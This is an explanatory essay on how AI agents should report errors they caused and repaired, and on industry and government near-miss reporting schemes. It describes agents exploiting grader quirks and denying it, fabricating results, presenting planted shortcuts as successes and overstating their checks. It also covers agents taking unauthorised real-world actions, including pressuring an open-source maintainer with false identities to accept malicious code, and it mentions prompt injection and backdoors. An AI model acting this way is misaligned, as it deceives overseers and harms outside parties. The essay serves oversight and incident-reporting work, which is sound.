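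The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a grader and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mentioned countries' populations in brackets. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk, while an ordinary Llama model flagged only 46.1% of those answers. The persona also passed 95.3% of the answers that did not exploit a quirk. This suggests that the persona used knowledge that a reader of the answers would not have. But the ordinary model had not been trained as a reviewer, which may explain part of the difference.

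Half of the answers in the test were faulty. If only 1% were faulty in normal use, then in every 1,000 answers the persona would flag about 10 faulty ones and 47 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be right.

The persona was also very bad at detecting invented statistics unless it had been trained specifically on them. The researchers suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, whereas when it exploits a grader, it represents that it is doing so. Every training conversation was in English and had only one exchange, so long agent runs need separate tests.

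### Unnoticed errors and lenient accounts

Honesty training can only help an agent report errors it knows about. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom withdraw wrong answers, and fail to do so when they believe the answer is right. Altering that belief changed how readily a model withdrew an answer. If the migrating agent believes it emptied the copy, it doesn't know there is an error to report.

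Clearer information from tools sometimes improves error reporting more than honesty training does. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents reported a tool's failure honestly when they were notified of it, and invented results mainly when nothing in their input revealed it. When the instructions included one added sentence naming a failure state, dishonest reports fell roughly tenfold. A company whose database tool returns "success" after a failed command should fix the tool before retraining the agent.

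In other cases, the agent does have the information. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents exploited a shortcut planted in a machine-learning task. In 43% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Honesty training is better suited to these cases than to errors the agent never noticed.

Even an agent that has the facts may judge its own actions too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, some of which the models had just produced. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work than when they saw the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code written to follow a malicious instruction planted in the files. Letting the models reason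 for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Confessions may have the same weakness, since the model writes them just after its own work, though Khullar and colleagues did not test this. A company could instead give the trajectory to a fresh copy of the model, which should be less lenient but may lack information the working agent had. The fresh copy is probably better at reporting a deleted table, because the trajectory contains both the command and the restore. It would be less useful for explaining why the agent chose that table.

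Asking an agent about its general habits is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with how they did behave. With direct questions, the average correlation was only 0.04, and the models tended to understate harmful behaviour. A manager who wants to know how often an agent deletes the wrong table should count those deletions in the trajectories.

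### Would it work for repaired mistakes?

None of these experiments measured whether an agent would report an innocent error it had already fixed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) comes closer, because it tests what models report after ordinary failures such as a browser timeout or a crashed test program. But in those tests the failure is still unresolved when the model writes its report, so the model has no repair to mention.

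Repaired errors may be easier to report than misconduct because they are less embarrassing and often leave evidence that a grader can check. But an agent may not regard them as shortcomings. If the migrating agent were asked only whether the result met the instructions, it could honestly answer yes. The request for a confession would also have to cover damage that the agent caused and repaired along the way.

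Researchers could test this by planting a misleading connection setting and selecting the runs in which the agent deletes the wrong table, notices and restores it. They would record whether the agent mentions the deletion in its final report, and then whether it does so when asked to confess. The test should include runs without the misleading setting, to measure how often the agent invents an error. It should also include an agent that is asked to confess but has had no honesty training, since the request alone may produce most of the admissions. The researchers should repeat the training several times, because one agent's candor could be due to chance, like that of the most candid of Feng and colleagues' 20 copies.

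## What should an agent's report say about the errors it fixed?

The eight-field format below for reporting a fixed error combines advice from aviation, software engineering and research on AI incidents. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The migration report, rewritten

Instead of "Migration complete, all checks passed", the agent could have opened with the result and the decision the manager has to make:

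"The customer records are in the new database, but some of this morning's changes may be missing. Please don't switch over until someone has checked. I deleted the live customer table by mistake and restored it from a backup."

The eight fields would follow, here with invented times and step numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What went wrong | At 10:42 I ran a command to delete every row in the copy. It emptied the live customer table, because the connection setting points there. |
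| What could have followed | The company would have lost the table if last night's backup had failed. |
| What caught it | I counted the rows afterwards and found none. I had not planned this check. |
| Which barriers remained | The nightly snapshot was the only one I know of. No permission limit or confirmation step stopped the command. |
| What was repaired | At 10:51 I restored the live table from the 02:00 snapshot, then refilled the copy and loaded the new database from it. |
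| Does the cause persist? | Yes. The connection setting still points to the live table. I worked around it by naming the copy in each command. |
| What was not verified | Whether customers added or changed records between 02:00 and 10:51, or saw errors while the table was empty. My final comparison could not detect missing records, because both sides came from the same snapshot. |
| Where to look in the log | Steps 41 to 58. The delete command is step 43. |

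### What each field is for

The entry on what went wrong gives the command, the table and the time so that an engineer can check it. Yang and colleagues recommend similar detail when an agent claims success. The agent should state which software version it means, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unchecked. They note that nobody has yet tested how such reports affect readers' decisions.

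An agent should also label its guesses. Of the 339 corrected claims in the study, 25 presented an unproven cause as established. If the migrating agent had not traced the deletion to the connection setting, it should have written "cause unknown".

The fields on what could have followed and which barriers remained come from a method for sorting aviation events. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes the method. Analysts judge what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had turned into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were. European Union rules also start from the most likely type of accident, according to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*.

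Analysts ask for the most credible outcome because almost any error looks catastrophic if they imagine the worst one. For the deletion, saying the table would have been lost is more useful than saying the company might conceivably have gone bankrupt. Including this field in the report also makes it harder to take the repair as proof that all is well, which matters because people in the hurricane experiments became less careful after near misses that seemed harmless.

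Airlines turn the two answers into a score, but an agent should probably leave scoring to someone else. ICAO warns that an organisation needs a model of its own barriers before it can use this method, that judging the barriers remains partly subjective, and that the method was designed only for aviation. An agent may not know its barriers. The migrating agent, for example, could not see whether a standby database would have taken over, so it should write only about the barriers it knows.

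The entry on what caught the error shows whether the same protection will be there next time, so the report records that the agent had not planned the row count.

The migrating agent repaired the damage but did not remove the cause. An opinion article published by Apolitical, a platform for public servants, describes a British case from July 2026 in which submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The service said generative AI may have been the source. Someone identified the false authorities before the main hearing, and the service then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. The writer points out that this review shows whether one lawyer repeated the error, but not whether colleagues still work the same way.

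Agents often let readers assume that they checked more than they did. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then told the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. The agent could have given the test result and said that it had not tried the real program. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates the full trajectories of coding agents, summarizes 32 reviews. The most common fault, found in 13 of them, was overstated or unverifiable claims about checks.

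An agent could also list everything it has not checked in this field, which would be accurate but nearly useless. Yang and colleagues warn that a grader who penalises only false claims will favour agents that leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one button. The best correction still lists the places that did get a tooltip and adds that the button was missed. The field should therefore cover only gaps that could change what the reader does next.

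The pointer to the log lets a reader check all the other entries and look for problems the agent didn't recognise. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful coding runs had poor processes, such as blind retries or missing checks. A reviewer can't reliably spot these from the finished code.

### Which errors should an agent report?

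The rewritten report is about forty times as long as the original, so an agent can't write one for every mistyped command. A reasonable threshold is to report an error if at least one of these is true:

- It touched live data, money, permissions or people outside the organisation.
- Only one barrier, or luck, kept it from causing harm.
- It keeps happening.

The list of things touched is based on Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which recommends closer monitoring when an agent's actions have high stakes or are hard to reverse. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Work in a test environment is reversible. An agent should therefore report a deletion in the live table even if the data was perfectly restored, but it usually doesn't need to report emptying its own scratch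 folder.

An error that changed nothing may still deserve a report. If a permission limit blocks the delete command, the live table stays intact, but the command would have emptied it if an engineer had loosened that limit the day before. The rule on repetition covers small errors with a fixable cause, such as using the same wrong file path in every run.

An agent can't apply the whole threshold by itself. It usually has no memory of earlier runs, so the software that collects the reports has to detect repeated errors. Someone has to tell the agent which tables are live and which are practice copies. The agent also can't report errors it didn't notice.

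### The cost of reading

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a week and recover from errors in 12% of them. If each of those runs produces a report, someone has to read 1,200 reports a week. At three minutes each, that takes 60 hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. If only 5% of the reports meet the threshold, one person can read the remaining 60 in three hours.

This saving depends on the threshold excluding the right 1,140 reports. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and a threshold can do either. A reviewer could test it by spending an extra hour a week on 20 of the excluded reports, chosen at random. If none of the 100 reports she read in five weeks was serious, up to 3% of the excluded reports, or about 34 a week, could still be serious by the rule of three. To lower that limit to one a week, she would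 have to read about 3,400. She would do better to sample mostly from runs in which the agent changed data, where a serious error is more likely.

### A note for the manager, counts for the engineer

The manager has to decide whether to switch to the new database, so she needs a short note rather than a list of mistyped commands. The engineer who maintains the agent needs error counts from all the runs, including errors too minor for a note. He should sort the counts by cause, what stopped the error, and agent version, and divide them by the number of runs.

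Suppose the wrong connection setting caused a deletion in 14 of the 10,000 runs. Each of the 14 managers would see one odd accident, but the engineer would see that all 14 deletions had the same cause and could prevent similar ones with a single correction.

A simple count gives a deleted table and a misdirected test message the same weight. ICAO recommends adding up the risk of events as well as counting them. Its scores run from 1 to 2,500, so one event with the top score adds as much to the total as 2,500 with the lowest. The total barely changes if agents start reporting more trivial errors, but one event with a misjudged score can dominate it. The engineer should look at both the count and the total.

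Another agent may also read the report. Yang and colleagues point out that agents resuming a long task rely on records from earlier sessions. The warning about the connection setting therefore has to go into those records too.

### How many errors do the reports miss?

As in hospitals, a rise in reported errors may only mean that agents are reporting a larger share of their errors. The engineer can estimate that share by comparing the agent's reports with a separate search. Suppose the agent reports 60 errors in a month, and a trace checker finds 90 in the same runs. If 45 errors are on both lists, the lists contain 105 different errors.

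Biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, examine the same method for software faults that two people look for separately. In the example, the agent reported 45 of the checker's 90 errors, or half. If it also reported half of the errors the checker missed, its 60 reports are half of the total:

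estimated total = 60 × 90 / 45 = 120

So the agent reported about half of the errors, and about 15 errors are on neither list. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects a bias in small samples. It gives 61 × 91 / 46 − 1, which is also about 120. The margin-of-error formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how completely two systems record cases of the disease, gives a 95% range of 108 to 132 errors, so the agent would have reported between 45% and 56% of them.

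That range allows only for chance. The method also assumes that the errors on one list are no more likely than other errors to be on the other list. This is usually false, because some errors are easy for everyone to find. The figures below are averages for an invented month with many hard errors:

| | Actual errors | Agent reports | Checker finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
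| Hard errors | 150 | 15 | 45 | 4.5 |
| All errors | 200 | 60 | 90 | 45 |

The engineer would see the same 60, 90 and 45 as before and estimate 120 errors, but there are 200, and the agent reported only 30% of them. Easy errors made up half of the checker's finds but only a quarter of all errors, so the agent looked more thorough than it was. If the engineer could tell easy errors from hard ones, he could estimate each kind separately and get 50 easy and 150 hard. But the estimate for hard errors would depend on four or five matches, so it could easily be far off.

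The problem is likely to be worse if the agent and the checker use related models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text from one developer. On one test set, the newer detector missed 36% of the texts that the older one missed, but only 4% of those that it caught. If the checker reads the agent's messages, its findings will also overlap more with the agent's reports, because it will easily find errors that the agent has acknowledged there, and the agent is more likely to report those errors.

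A checker may be unable to detect some errors. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of programs that label agents' behaviour, found that one detector's rule could not represent an event the audit calls "quiet replacement". Such events made up between 10% and 85% of the faults that could be judged.

The estimate can also be too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of records of deaths at work in Norway, explains that this happens when being in one source makes a case less likely to be in the other. An engineer could cause this by designing the checker to look for the kinds of error that agents leave out. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 20 of the checker's 90 finds were not errors, and none of the 20 was on the agent's list, the corrected estimate would be 60 × 70 / 45, or about 93. Someone therefore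 has to confirm the checker's finds before using the formula.

A third source, such as the database's own log, would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, because you need a third to assess whether the other two depend on each other.

Researchers disagree about how useful the method is with only two inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive because they asked whether an estimate led to the right decision. In their example, inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, and the method estimates a total of 24. The estimate implies that they found 83% of the faults when they found only 67%,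 but a company that requires at least 57% would correctly accept the inspection.

The engineer has to decide whether the agent's reports are complete enough to rely on. If the estimate of the share of errors it reported is biased, it is most likely too high. An estimate of 50% is therefore a good reason not to rely on the reports, but an estimate of 95% would be weaker evidence that he can.

### How readers react to a disclosed error

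Even a complete report can make its reader trust an agent too much. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a social chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source did. Ratings of its expertise differed by a similar amount.

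The chatbot had made the same mistakes in every group. Some extra trust is reasonable, because finding one's own error takes some ability. But the study had no group without mistakes, so it can't show whether correcting an error fully preserved trust or only reduced the loss. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that did include this comparison, and agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. If managers react the same way, they could give an agent wider permissions after reading "I deleted the live table and restored it."

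*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) suggests that people may react this way because they see a visible correction as a sign that the workflow has safeguards. In the migration, that sign would be misleading, because the snapshot was the only safeguard that worked and nobody has added another.

Disclosure can also reduce trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined how users responded when chatbots apologised for errors. When the chatbot had invented information, about 18% expressed distrust and 15% expected to change how they used the AI. For ordinary factual mistakes, both figures were about 9%. Users who distrust a chatbot may still use it in the same way, so a company should measure both how managers feel about the agent and what they do after reading a report.

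There is less evidence about readers' attention. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience asked ChatGPT to make charts. They checked little of its work and tended to respond only after something appeared to go wrong. A note about missing records would give the manager a reason to look, but if every report noted some trivial slip, she would probably start skipping the notes. That is an inference from how people handle frequent warnings, and none of these studies tested it.

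Yang and colleagues found that when users had to discover a false claim themselves, they sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with it. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of them were probably annoyed by the broken software rather than the report.

None of this research covers managers reading about a repaired error in an agent's work. Until somebody tests that, the safest order is what the reader has to do, what may still be wrong, and then the repair. A company could test this order by counting how many managers check the morning's records before they switch databases.

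### What the logs have to keep

A pointer to the log is useless if the company has deleted the log or never recorded the relevant step. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend putting some information in an incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Relevant parts of the log, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including prompts, reasoning and actions, with times |
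| The system | Exact versions of the model and system, and settings such as the random seed | Details of training and design, and a list of changes in each version |
| The tools | Each tool's name, version and powers | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They wrote these recommendations for events that cause harm, but said people could also use their framework for hazards. In the migration, the state of the tools matters most. The agent's commands show that it emptied and restored the table, but only the database's records can show what customers added that morning. The engineer can use the agent's exact version to tell whether a later update might have fixed the problem.

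Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the model's written reasoning, because it may reveal a false assumption, such as a belief that the setting pointed to the copy. They caution that this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

The Apolitical article describes Draft One, a product that drafts police reports from body-camera audio and lets agencies keep the original draft. Without that draft, the writer says, "a corrected error can disappear inside the finished document".

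Full logs are expensive to store and often contain private information, so companies delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default period, extended if an event needs further investigation. They also recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

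A recovered error may not prompt anyone to keep the run's log for longer than usual. If a customer complains after six weeks that her new address has vanished, a log with a 30-day limit will already have been deleted. A report above the threshold should therefore automatically extend how long that run's log is kept. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. Those customers would have to save the relevant steps themselves when the agent files its report.

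## Who outside the organisation should hear of an agent's near misses?

The company in the migration example can correct its own connection setting, but other companies may run the same agent with the same database tool. Suppose 200 companies do, and each one's agent empties a live table by mistake once every four years on average. That makes about 50 such deletions a year. If one company in ten has no usable backup, about five of those tables are lost for good. The other 45 deletions are near misses, and hearing about them could have alerted the companies without backups to the risk.

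Outsiders may also be the only people who can remove the cause. A company can tell its own staff to name the table in every command, but only the maker of the tool can make it require confirmation before a deletion. Eurasia Review makes a similar point about AI systems shared by a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer. A failure that one discovers may matter to the others, who need a comparable account of what the agent did, what boundary it crossed and what followed.

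A near miss is worth reporting outside the company when its cause lies in something other people use, or when the agent reached someone outside the company. Many near misses meet neither condition. For example, if an engineer mistyped a setting that exists only at her company, nobody else can learn much from it.

### A stranger as the barrier

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm from any of the runs. Eurasia Review cautions against reading these numbers as a failure rate for commercial agents, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet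 access and switched off some safeguards.

The maintainer was the barrier, though the testers had not planned this. Someone in that position sees a suspicious contribution from a stranger and may never learn that an AI agent wrote it. The people running the agent have its trajectory, but they can't tell from it whether the maintainer spotted the danger at once or nearly accepted the code. The maintainer and the people running the agent need to talk to find out how strong the barrier was. Other maintainers would also benefit from hearing about the near miss, since the next one might be busier or more trusting.

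### Access that went unreported for 84 days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. The notice came 84 days after the access, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

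At least a month of that delay passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so a reporting deadline that started on discovery could have shortened only the rest. The article also reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

The outside organisation may find such events sooner, because its own computers record who used them. The article therefore recommends that companies keep these logs where an agent can't alter them, and treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. The advice is sound, although Mitiga's executive has an interest in it because the company's business is security. Information also has to travel in both directions, because an agency that notices strange activity on its portal needs to know whom to ask about it.

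### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The main industry proposal for sharing such events came from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia announced the coalition in July 2026, a few days after news broke that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and now runs the alliance, asked for comments on a draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish advice and reusable tests. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the proposal.

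Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an AI system that accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, or that breached confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised, as well as "certain near misses". These events would be reportable even if they resulted from an honest mistake, since the draft reads, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

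Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers if their data may credibly have been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
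| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Representatives from across the AI industry would govern the exchange so that no single company or sector controlled its findings. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

NASA's reporting system for pilots leaves accidents to other investigators and learns mostly from individuals who describe events that ended safely. The Linux Foundation cites it as a model for SAFE, but describes it as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, also told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, but he compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, a comparison that fits an accident investigation better. SAFE would take reports from companies, on a deadline and with the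 technical evidence attached, mostly about events in which something had already gone wrong.

Pilots who report get anonymity and some relief from penalties, while SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, argues that such a system depends on people telling the truth, and that SAFE lacks the neutral data holder and the immunity that make aviation's reporters willing to do so. Axios reports that the alliance is relying instead on the existing cybersecurity practice of companies sharing information about attackers. An Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback". But a SAFE report would often describe the company's own failure, rather than what someone else did, as is usual when companies share information about attackers.

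The FAA could promise pilots leniency because it was the body that would have punished them. The alliance couldn't make the same promise. A private group can promise not to expel a member, but it can't stop a customer from suing or a regulator from opening a case.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. In October, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of companies that wanted to join the alliance. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), the members included Microsoft and Mistral but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The absence of those four companies would weaken the exchange. If one of their models causes a near miss, the members can warn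 each other, but the company that could retrain the model has not committed to taking part.

### What US agencies call a near miss

On 16 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that use such agents may apply it too. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

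The agencies define an SI control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

This definition measures how close an agent came to escaping control, not how close it came to causing harm, so an incident need not affect anyone outside. The agent had already acted far outside its task when the maintainer refused the malicious code, so the attempt was probably a control incident, though safety researchers in most fields would call it a near miss. Under the SAFE draft, the same attempt might count only as a near miss, because the agent never got into the project.

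The migration is harder to classify. The company meant the agent to work on the copy, and nobody told it to touch the live table. If a permission limit had blocked the delete command, the event could have been a control near-miss. The command went through, so it could be a control incident, because the agencies make no exception for honest mistakes. But someone would have to decide whether the deletion was significant and whether preparing a copy counts as setting a limit. If the agent had instead miscalculated a customer's refund and corrected it before paying, it would have stayed within its task, so the event would be neither. A company that used this definition for all its internal reporting would miss many ordinary recovered errors.

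### When an attacker caused the action

The agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed. One example is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Another is a model deliberately built to misbehave when it receives a signal. In both cases the agencies treat the agent as following instructions, so they don't count its action as the primary cause of a control incident.

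The distinction is reasonable because an agent that obeys a planted instruction needs a different repair from one that oversteps by itself. Attacks also have their own reporting rules. US law already defines a cybersecurity incident to include events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, which covers some near misses. TechRadar's writer still calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that might become victims.

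The cause of a near miss may still be unknown when the first report is due. Suppose an agent tries to email a customer list to a stranger and a filter blocks the message. The agent might have misread its task or followed an instruction planted in a supplier's invoice, and an engineer could need a week to find out which. If she has to choose between two reporting channels on the first day, she may choose wrongly or delay the report. It would be safer to accept the report first and sort it by cause later.

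### Sharing with the government

According to National Law Review, organisations are asked to share information about control incidents and near misses voluntarily with centres at NIST and the NSA, after meeting any legal duties. They should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it compromised. They should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target.

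The agencies also want organisations to set up channels for receiving incident reports from outsiders. The maintainer, or an official at a government portal, could use such a channel to send a warning. This could be one of the more useful practices for near misses, because outsiders may be the first to notice an agent that its operator has lost track of.

Companies may hesitate to send an agent's records to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency, particularly if they have customers abroad. Eurasia Review notes that there is no common international record of such failures and near misses. The American arrangements may change. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine what information sharing and reporting AI incidents require, and may extend its general guide on incident response to cover harmful malfunctions that involve no attacker.

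### What the law requires

The laws now in force mostly cover harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents. A near miss leads to none of these outcomes, so it falls outside the definition.

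California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind doesn't require harm, so it can include near misses, but only extreme ones.

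New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 also covered some events that showed an increased risk of critical harm without causing any, but the state then rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely. In Congress, a Senate bill would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

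None of these laws would require the company in the migration to tell anyone in government that its agent had emptied a table and restored it. Privacy law might require a report if customers' personal records had been permanently lost.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents with AI systems already in use. It groups the most advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because all four could pose extreme risks to national security.

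Experience in other fields suggests that a duty to report works only if somebody can tell when people ignore it. It works at American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, but it failed at the Ontario hospital, where staff could fix an error without anyone else knowing. An agent's recovered errors are usually more like those at the hospital, because the evidence is in a log on the company's own computers and no victim will complain. To enforce a duty to report these errors, inspectors would need the right to read a random sample of trajectories.

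Forcing people to report can also make their reports less informative. The British train drivers who risked losing their driving duties said little when managers interviewed them. A company that faces a fine will probably have lawyers write its report, and they will include little beyond what the law requires.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI. Its definition of an incident is broad enough to include near misses, but it acknowledges that this definition may not work in practice and that people had not agreed on one as of July 2025. The comparison covers compulsory thresholds, voluntary channels, and whether a regulator or another kind of agency runs the system. These choices are separate, so a government can use more than one scheme. American aviation, for example,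 has compulsory accident reports and a confidential system for pilots' errors, and a different agency receives each.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes a similar distinction. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn from each other, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body.

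A sensible way to divide compulsory from voluntary reporting for agents is by whether the agent acted on somebody outside the organisation. If it did, reporting should be compulsory even when no harm followed. The outsider has a right to know and may have its own evidence, which makes concealment riskier. Both the Medicare access and the attempt on the open-source project would qualify. For errors that stayed inside the company, confidential voluntary reports are likely to yield more, because a government can't punish a failure to report that it can't detect.

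### Secrets, lawsuits and unread reports

Under voluntary sharing, a company can lose money by filing a report that benefits the group as a whole. Suppose a report of the migration's near miss would save each of the 200 companies $50,000 on average, $10 million in total, but would expose the company that files it to an expected $100,000 in legal costs. The report would save a hundred times what it costs, but the company would lose $50,000 by filing it. When a questioner suggested that alliance members might not share with rivals, Weatherford acknowledged the difficulty and said market pressures would always lead someone to ask whether sharing is best for their company.

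Prompts and tool calls can reveal a company's methods and its customers' data, so an exchange should ask for a short account first and for the full trajectory only when an investigator needs it. Hiding names is harder than in aviation. NASA can delete an airport's name from a pilot's report and the report is still useful, but a warning about an agent is far less useful if nobody can tell which model and tool it concerns. The exchange could remove the name of the company that used the agent and keep the names of the model and the tool. That would protect a company with thousands of competitors, but it wouldn't protect the developer.

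Liability is the harder objection. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably, and the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. A near-miss report could then help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger and did too little about it. The agencies don't address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court, and the law firm advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may protect a company, but it gives the lawyer a reason to keep the findings from other users of the same tool. Legislators could reduce the conflict by barring the use of a confidential report as evidence while letting courts use the underlying logs, much as the rules for pilots' reports do.

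Even if companies sent reports, somebody would have to analyse them. With the reporting threshold suggested earlier, a company with 10,000 runs a week produced 60 reports. If 120 members each sent that many, the exchange would receive 7,200 a week, nearly three times the weekly number NASA's system received in 2025. Reading them for three minutes each would occupy nine people full time, before anyone investigated a case. Software could group similar reports, but people would still have to persuade toolmakers to change default settings.

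Companies should pass on only near misses that have a cause others may share or that affected someone outside the company. The exchange should also publish what changed after each warning. NASA, for example, can point to a chart that the FAA agreed to correct. If SAFE opens, a comparable result would be a database tool that was changed to ask for confirmation before emptying a live table, because another company's agent had once emptied one.
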